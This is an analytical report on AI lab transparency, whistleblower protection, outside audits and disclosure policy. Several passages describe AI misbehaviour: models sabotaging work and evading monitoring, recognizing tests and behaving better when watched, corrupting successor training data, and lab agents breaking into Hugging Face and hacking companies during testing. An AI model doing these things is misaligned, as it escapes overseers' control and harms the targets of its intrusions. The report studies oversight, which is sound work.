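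Whether OpenAI was right to dismiss Korbak depends largely on how clear its rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. If Korbak broke a clear rule, OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss him, since permission to talk to METR wouldn't have allowed him to share everything. If the rule was unclear or didn't yet exist, OpenAI punished him for guessing wrong. Balesni's precautions don't settle his case either, because he and the company may have disagreed about which details were sensitive.

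Wang's account makes it harder to believe that OpenAI fired all three simply for talking to METR, because the reason she was given concerned an executive's email. OpenAI may still have treated her minor mistake as a serious one because it wanted her gone. An independent lawyer could compare the written rules in force that summer with the investigation's findings and with OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches, then publish a conclusion without revealing the information involved.

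Google had a similar dispute in January 2021, when it locked Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who had publicly criticized its treatment of Gebru, out of its network. Google said an account had shared thousands of files with outsiders, according to Fortune (2021). Safety and ethics researchers handle confidential material every day, so a company that wants to remove a critic can probably find some breach, and a critic who committed a serious breach can easily call it a pretext.

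The three researchers said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They no longer work at OpenAI and offered no survey or count, so we don't know how widespread the fear is. But it would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to fire them. A safety researcher who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, and the easiest precaution is to tell METR less. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which it could do without admitting fault.

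### Whom whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives whistleblower protections to frontier lab employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by a lab losing control of a model. A lab may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, and it may not punish them for doing so.

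The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's response.

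SB 53 doesn't protect someone who takes the same information to a journalist, a university scientist or METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably had the right kind of job to qualify, but even if Korbak had given METR evidence of a catastrophic risk, the law would not have protected him, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation.

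The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add nationwide protection for employees and contractors, whatever their role. It would cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to reach SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the company would not have to have broken any law. Employees could report to Congress as well as to regulators, and no contract could waive their rights. But the bill wouldn't protect people who leak to the press or outside researchers either.

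British law is broader in one respect for DeepMind's London staff, because it can protect a worker who reports a danger to anyone's health or safety even if the employer has done nothing illegal. It also overrides any contract that would prevent a protected report. A report to the press can be protected too, but the conditions are stricter than for a report to the employer or a regulator. A general complaint that Google is reckless might not qualify, so the lifetime clause could still apply to it.

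### An employee finds a result that contradicts a public claim

Suppose a California lab has told the public that its monitoring catches 95% of a model's sabotage attempts. An employee on the safety team then finds an unpublished test in which the monitoring caught only 60%.

She should first find out whether the two tests are comparable. The unpublished test may have used a newer model or harder attacks, so both numbers could be correct. If nobody can explain the difference, she can report it to her manager or through the lab's anonymous channel. SB 53 protects that report if she reasonably believes that the gap creates a catastrophic danger or that the lab has broken the law.

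She can also go to the attorney general. SB 53 forbids labs to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the lab announced the 95% before running the second test, it may not have broken the law. If it repeated the number afterwards without mentioning the worse result, that excuse would be much weaker. She is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, even if she can't prove it.

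SB 53's special protections would not cover a colleague in sales who came across the same file. California's general whistleblower law would probably still protect a report to the attorney general, because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk would violate state law.

Telling an outside evaluator is riskier. If her lab has hired METR to examine its monitoring, the agreement may entitle METR to see the test, but she would be wise to get written permission before sending it. If she sends the file to a reporter, she breaches confidentiality and SB 53 doesn't protect her. If she isn't bound by a non-disparagement clause, she may be able to say publicly that she distrusts the lab's claims about monitoring, but outsiders would have little reason to believe her over the company unless she also gave them the number.

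Her protection also depends on what the test measured. If the hidden result showed that a chatbot often encouraged users' delusions, many people might suffer, but probably not in a single incident, so SB 53 would be unlikely to help her. The general law might protect her if the lab's public claim was deceptive enough to break consumer-protection rules.

Other researchers may learn little even from a successful report to the attorney general. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual summary of employees' reports, but the information must be anonymized and aggregated. Someone studying how to monitor AI models would probably never see the 60% figure.

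### Speaking together

Employees can still speak out in large groups, which are much harder for a company to dismiss than three people. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI, and Wang came up with the term "pacing."

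The letter is weaker evidence that employees can criticize their own employer, since it asked the government to act and did not accuse any particular lab. A protest at Google is a better test. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 employees signed an open letter against the company's deal with the Pentagon, and that several criticized it in the press and on social media. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind also voted by 98% to seek union recognition, as part of a campaign to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI.

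Both letters expressed opinions about matters that were already public, so an employee could sign either without disclosing anything confidential. An employee who added an unpublished test result would face the same legal risks as someone disclosing it alone.

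## What outside reviewers can see and check

Lab employees can tell outsiders very little without risking their jobs, so outsiders mostly depend on the access a lab chooses to give them. Some can only read its papers, while others now have desks in its offices. Reviewers with more access can check more of the lab's safety claims, but they usually have to accept more limits on what they publish.

### From reading papers to working inside the lab

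Suppose a lab says that its newest model doesn't sabotage the work people give it, and that its monitoring would catch any attempt.

An outsider who has only a lab's published papers can check the reasoning behind its methods. If the lab shares its code and data, the outsider can also repeat the experiments on a model with public weights. That may be enough to test a general claim, for example that a certain kind of training makes sabotage less likely. But the outsider has to trust that the lab used this training on its newest model and that it worked there.

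Readers of a system card can judge whether the test results support the lab's conclusion and whether the model did worse than the previous one. They have to trust that the lab ran the tests well and reported any bad results. The Transparency Index found that readers often have too little detail to check how well the tests were run, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

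Once the lab releases the model, anyone can test it. One clear case of sabotage would disprove the lab's claim, but showing that the model is safe is much harder. If a researcher runs 3,000 realistic tasks and sees no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day would sabotage about 1,000 of them. The researcher also can't see the lab's in-house monitoring.

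Testing before release lets outsiders find problems while the lab can still fix them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can show that a model considered sabotage and decided against it, or that it suspected it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real work, so testers still can't fully verify its everyday behavior.

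Stephen Casper and colleagues originally argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that black-box testing is not enough for an audit. An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs but can't look inside it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so the auditor can try almost none of them.

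White-box access includes the model's weights and internal calculations. Auditors can use these to work out which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, which is much faster than guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that earlier training suppressed.

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the lab's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. In the sabotage example, auditors might find in the training records that the lab had accidentally rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes. They would still have to trust that the records were complete and that the lab was using the same model it had shown them. Labs worry that wider access makes theft easier, but Casper and colleagues pointed out that auditors can study a model through a secure interface or on the lab's premises without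 taking a copy.

Reviewers who work inside the lab can check what its staff do as well as what its model does. They can find out which teams' work the monitoring covers and what happened after the last alert. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. In October 2026, METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps that no outsider could have known about.

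Even these reviewers have to trust the lab to some extent. When METR studied in 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

### Why internal deployment is the hardest case

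A lab may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. During that time, outsiders have no public model to test and may have no system card to read. In November 2026, Axios reported on employees who think some models are too unsafe to release. Keeping such a model private protects the public from misuse, but not from mistakes the lab makes while using it internally.

Labs also use these models for some of their most sensitive work. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned model helping with AI research could put security holes in the lab's code or corrupt the training data for its successor. Someone who tested the successor after release might find odd behavior but have no way to trace it to the earlier model.

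Tests of a model's public version can mislead because the lab may run the same model internally with fewer safeguards. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that published evaluations may not have reflected how labs actually used their models (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). OpenAI intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing while running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions.

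A lab can have a good reason to test a model without filters, since it can't measure how well the model hacks if a filter keeps blocking it. But outsiders who test the public version learn little about these riskier runs. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Charnock and colleagues want labs to report on their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a lab would report how long its models usually work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and whether it has tried to make them fool its monitoring. It would also report scores on a few standard tests after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. These rules would cover any model that does sensitive research or engineering work inside the lab, even if the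 lab also sold it to the public.

Under this proposal, the public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted reviewers would get the details. That would protect a lab's research plans, but a summary can leave out the fact that matters most. If a lab says people review "most" changes to its training code, the true figure could be 55% or 99%.

According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than double the earlier pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was not clearly false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speedup of something like 1.5.

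In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to the private data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had trouble making that case.

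### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions. At the top level, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

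The proposal describes level 1 as the best practice of the time and recommends it for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced labs, it recommends level 2 as a near-term goal, in which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so no audit available now is guaranteed to catch a lab that skillfully deceives its auditors.

Audit results would also expire when the facts behind them changed. Suppose an auditor approves a lab's monitoring in March, and in April the lab lets a new model work alone for days instead of hours. The March conclusion may no longer hold, even if the monitoring is the same. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each conclusion is valid, and combine occasional deep reviews with automated checks.

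It also asks auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. A nonprofit body with government-approved standards would audit the auditors, like the board that oversees American accounting firms. Many of the proposal's coauthors work for organizations that would audit AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know from experience what labs refuse to show, but they also have an interest in the auditing industry's growth.

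### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Outside evaluators had far less access a few years earlier. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said that METR should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on them was informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators would see evidence it couldn't make public and would publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

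OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

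*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plans for the other two. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire will help debug and monitor training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

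The main terms compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff; Accenture is also an evaluator | Apollo Research (six people), METR, Transluce and Goodfire; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A set of agreed questions for each assessor |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other confidential information |
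| Delay and veto | No veto over METR's reports | Can ask for delays; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Payment | None to METR for its 2026 research assessment, apart from free model use; Anthropic pays Accenture | None to Transluce, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |

In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can redact. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

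Transluce says its access is not "employee-like." It can ask OpenAI for more and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements and thinks it picked good evaluators, but he argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027.

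The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious limit. Transluce will be able to study at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has released. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives people, the committee can act, but other researchers won't know to look for the same problem elsewhere.

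Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which is an unusual restriction. This protects OpenAI from a report based on one engineer's mistake. But if an engineer mentions that people often switch off a monitor, and no log shows it, the remark may never reach the public. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

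Labs don't always use their power to restrict outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let Anthropic block the review entirely or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In a March review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) assessed five redactions and thought that disclosing the passages wouldn't have improved public understanding much, though it had a reservation about one redaction.

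Anthropic redacted much more of METR's study of its research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it announced in October, but the study began in August and may have been done under older terms.

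Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." If Anthropic redacts as much under the new terms, readers will get an independent opinion but have little way to check it.

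### Does private review replace open science with permission?

Anyone can criticize a published paper, but an embedded evaluator needs the lab's permission to enter and often to see particular files. The lab can choose evaluators who are unlikely to embarrass it, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks accounting rules would probably disqualify some of METR's people from auditing Anthropic.

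METR's study of Anthropic's research speed illustrates the complaint about staff. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work on a company that is changing very quickly. If those few people misread a graph that Anthropic then redacts, nobody outside can correct them.

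Money could also weaken a reviewer's independence. METR avoids the most obvious problem by taking no payment for the study. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are still no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

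Embedded evaluators can see things that no paper would show. A lab has little reason to write a paper about an alert that its staff ignored, and most readers of a paper can't ask for the records behind it. Even if a lab published all its finished research, outsiders would still know little about how it currently uses its models.

METR has also disagreed with a lab that gives it access. In May 2026, it found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. A few months later, Anthropic gave METR more access, so the criticism didn't end the relationship. But METR hasn't yet had to tell Anthropic to stop a valuable project, which would put more strain on its independence.

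Private review and open research suit different questions. A few people with the right access can determine whether a lab's monitoring covers every team. But if a sabotage test doesn't actually measure sabotage, thousands of researchers are more likely than six to find the flaw. Labs could let evaluators publish their testing methods even when the results contain secrets. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

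Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions. A lab might also publish less and point to its evaluators when people complain. We could look for this by checking whether labs' system cards become less detailed after embedded evaluators start work.

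Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made some staff there more cautious.

### Independent researchers and safe harbors

Researchers without an agreement with the company can usually test only its public models. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it to, which usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company sees the same messages a criminal would send and may close the account. It could also sue for breach of contract, and it is unclear how American anti-hacking law applies to this kind of testing.

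Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows its rules for reporting problems. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Since companies can't easily tell researchers from criminals, universities or nonprofits could vouch for people in advance.

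Protection against account closures may matter more in practice than protection against lawsuits. Few researchers have been sued, but many could lose months of work if a company closed their account halfway through a project. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because researchers' main obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms.

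*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. It also recommends that these protections leave no gap in liability, so that an auditor who carelessly leaks a dangerous method is still responsible. Strict conditions could exclude a graduate student who has found a real problem but doesn't work for an accredited auditor.

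A safe harbor also doesn't give researchers more access to the lab. They could attack the public model without fear of reprisal, but they still couldn't see its training records or learn how the company uses it internally.

### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

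The law also requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. A lab may redact trade secrets and security details from its public documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

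New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused. Signatories to that chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. According to the requirement quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing and evaluating other models. The public may see only a summary of the report, and sometimes nothing at all.

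The code also contains a kind of safe harbor. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their released models and not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow rules such as leaving users' private data alone.

The US government also tests frontier models, but outsiders know very little about how. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which dangers the government looks for or what a model would have to do to fail.

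## Publishing safety findings while withholding capability research

Anthropic publishes much of its safety research but little of its capability research, and OpenAI expected a similar division in its 2018 Charter. Before either policy, Krakovna (2016) asked in *Clopen AI* which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. There is a reasonable case that publishing capability research is dangerous, but it is harder to show that outsiders can rely on the safety findings a lab chooses to release while it withholds the rest.

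### How publishing could make a race more dangerous

Bostrom's main worry about openness is that it would narrow the gaps between developers of very advanced AI. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can get near the front. Suppose the leading lab is nine months ahead and needs six months to make its finished system safe. It can stop to do that work and still be ahead. But if publishing its methods has cut its lead to three months, a less careful rival will overtake it before the work is done.

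A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system worse at its job. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A lab with a big lead could use the slow version for a while, but a lab with a small lead would be overtaken. The more developers there are near the front, the harder it is for them all to agree to wait.

How much a rival gains from a published method depends partly on the computing power needed to use it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to work out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A small group could test ideas like these. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable help only in big training runs. Publishing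 therefore probably helps other well-funded labs most, and these are the rivals that matter in Bostrom's argument.

Bostrom also saw a good case for letting outsiders contribute. Secrecy stops them from helping with either capability or safety, but their help matters more for safety. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works and much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may care more about safety because they don't profit from the product. Bostrom also thought openness would make it less likely that a small group monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI.

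He concluded that openness about safety techniques is "unambiguously good," as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things. That is close to the compromise the labs favor.

### When knowing a rival's progress adds risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

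A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by about ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε/n to the risk that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety.

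If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e at 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. It takes no more precautions than this because the second team would then find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

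These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for a few cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When two bitter rivals learn each other's capability, the risk rises from 33% to 42%. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. If it also knows its rival's capability, it cuts corners even when it is strong but only slightly ahead. In the third row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more than skill, knowing everyone's capability instead lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

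The safest column is of little use to frontier labs because it applies only when teams know nothing about their own capability, and labs test their models constantly. In practice, the choice is between the last two columns, and either can be safer.

The model also supports a different kind of secrecy from the one labs practice. In the model, the dangerous information is how capable each team is, which AI labs reveal when they publish test scores. Publishing a training method would raise rivals' capability, an effect the model leaves out because it holds capability fixed. Labs that followed the model in a bitter race would hide their scores, but they usually publish scores and hide methods. Hiding scores would also deprive outsiders of some of the most useful evidence about an AI system's dangers.

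The model also holds enmity fixed, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Letting openness reduce enmity could change the answer. In the first row, two secretive teams face a 33% risk. If openness halved their enmity, they would move to the last column of the second row, where the risk is 23%.

The teams in the model also know exactly how safe their systems are, and nobody discovers an easier way to make AI safe. Real developers misjudge safety and learn from one another. These are the main reasons to publish safety findings, so we can't use the model to judge whether publishing them is worthwhile. The model also has only one race with one winner, whereas real labs release many AI systems and can learn from smaller accidents.

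### The cryptographic weaknesses that two labs kept secret

Secrecy is easier to defend when people could use a result directly to cause harm. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

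Most people could accept withholding the methods here, because defenders can act without them. A bank can protect its customers by switching to the new cryptography standards, which are already public. Attackers would gain far more from the details than defenders would. Switching also takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while British guidance gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

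Anthropic was more open in July about two other attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both and reported that neither affected any system in use. The contrast suggests that the silence in December came from fear of harm and not just a habit of secrecy.

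Outsiders could confirm a little of the December announcement. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. But the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation may not have been independent. A simple mistake is also less likely because two labs found weaknesses separately, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

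The public still doesn't know which standards are affected, or whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that without these details, speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Partial disclosure can therefore cause some harm.

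How easily the labs could prove their claim depends on what they found. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete break by running the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to check. Even with a computer-verified proof, human experts often have to confirm that the theorem describes the real problem.

Google had tried to get round this problem in March with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true without revealing how to do what it describes. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that a future quantum computer could break a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous requirement. Google published a proof that it had the necessary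 quantum circuits but kept the circuits secret.

Google's attempt to prove its result while keeping the circuits secret went badly. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm exploited software bugs to forge a proof of a better result. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, then published circuits that used nearly as few qubits as Google's and fewer operations. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the secret had lasted 63 days.

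Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, originally wanted to publish them. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he explained that people need to know what resources an attack would require to make good decisions about defense. An earlier Google paper already contained the main technique, and announcing that a solution existed encouraged others to look for it. Ivezic quotes him as concluding, "We should just publish openly."

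Secrecy about the December weaknesses will probably last longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less than Google did. But if two labs found weaknesses separately, a third could too, so withholding the methods helps only if people replace the vulnerable cryptography first. Babbush and Neven describe the usual compromise in computer security, in which the finder keeps a flaw secret for a limited time, sometimes with a strict deadline, while others fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their methods.

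Most capability research doesn't fit this pattern. Nobody can install an update that protects them from a rival's better training method, and publishing the method may never become harmless. A lab that withholds it on safety grounds must rely on the argument about races, which is much less certain than the argument for hiding a working attack.

### Safety methods that make models more capable

Some methods improve both safety and capability, so a lab can't always publish its safety research while withholding its capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots safer and also made them profitable. Training a model to notice its own mistakes could prevent some accidents and also let the model work alone for longer. A lab worried about helping its rivals might therefore withhold its most effective safety methods.

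Rivals are more likely to use a safety method that has commercial benefits. If one method made a model 10% worse at its job and another made it 5% better, most labs in a close race would ignore the first and adopt the second. Publishing the second might therefore do more for safety, even though it would also speed rivals up. Whether publishing is worthwhile depends on how much safer and how much faster it makes rivals, and the lab may not know either in advance.

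The overlap between safety and capability research is a weaker excuse for withholding test results. A lab can report, for example, that its model lied to users in 4% of trials, and describe the trials, without explaining how it trained the model. Some tests contain dangerous details, such as instructions for making a weapon, but the lab can remove those and publish the rest.

### Results that outsiders can't repeat

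Safety findings may be hard to check without the capability research behind them. Say a lab reports that a new kind of training cut its model's rate of deception from 8% to 1%, but doesn't describe the training data. A university team tries the method on an open-weight model and sees no improvement. The team can't tell whether the lab's result is wrong or depends on something the lab left out.

This problem is smaller for general findings, because outsiders can test them on several open-weight models. Private review can fill some of the gap for claims about one particular model.

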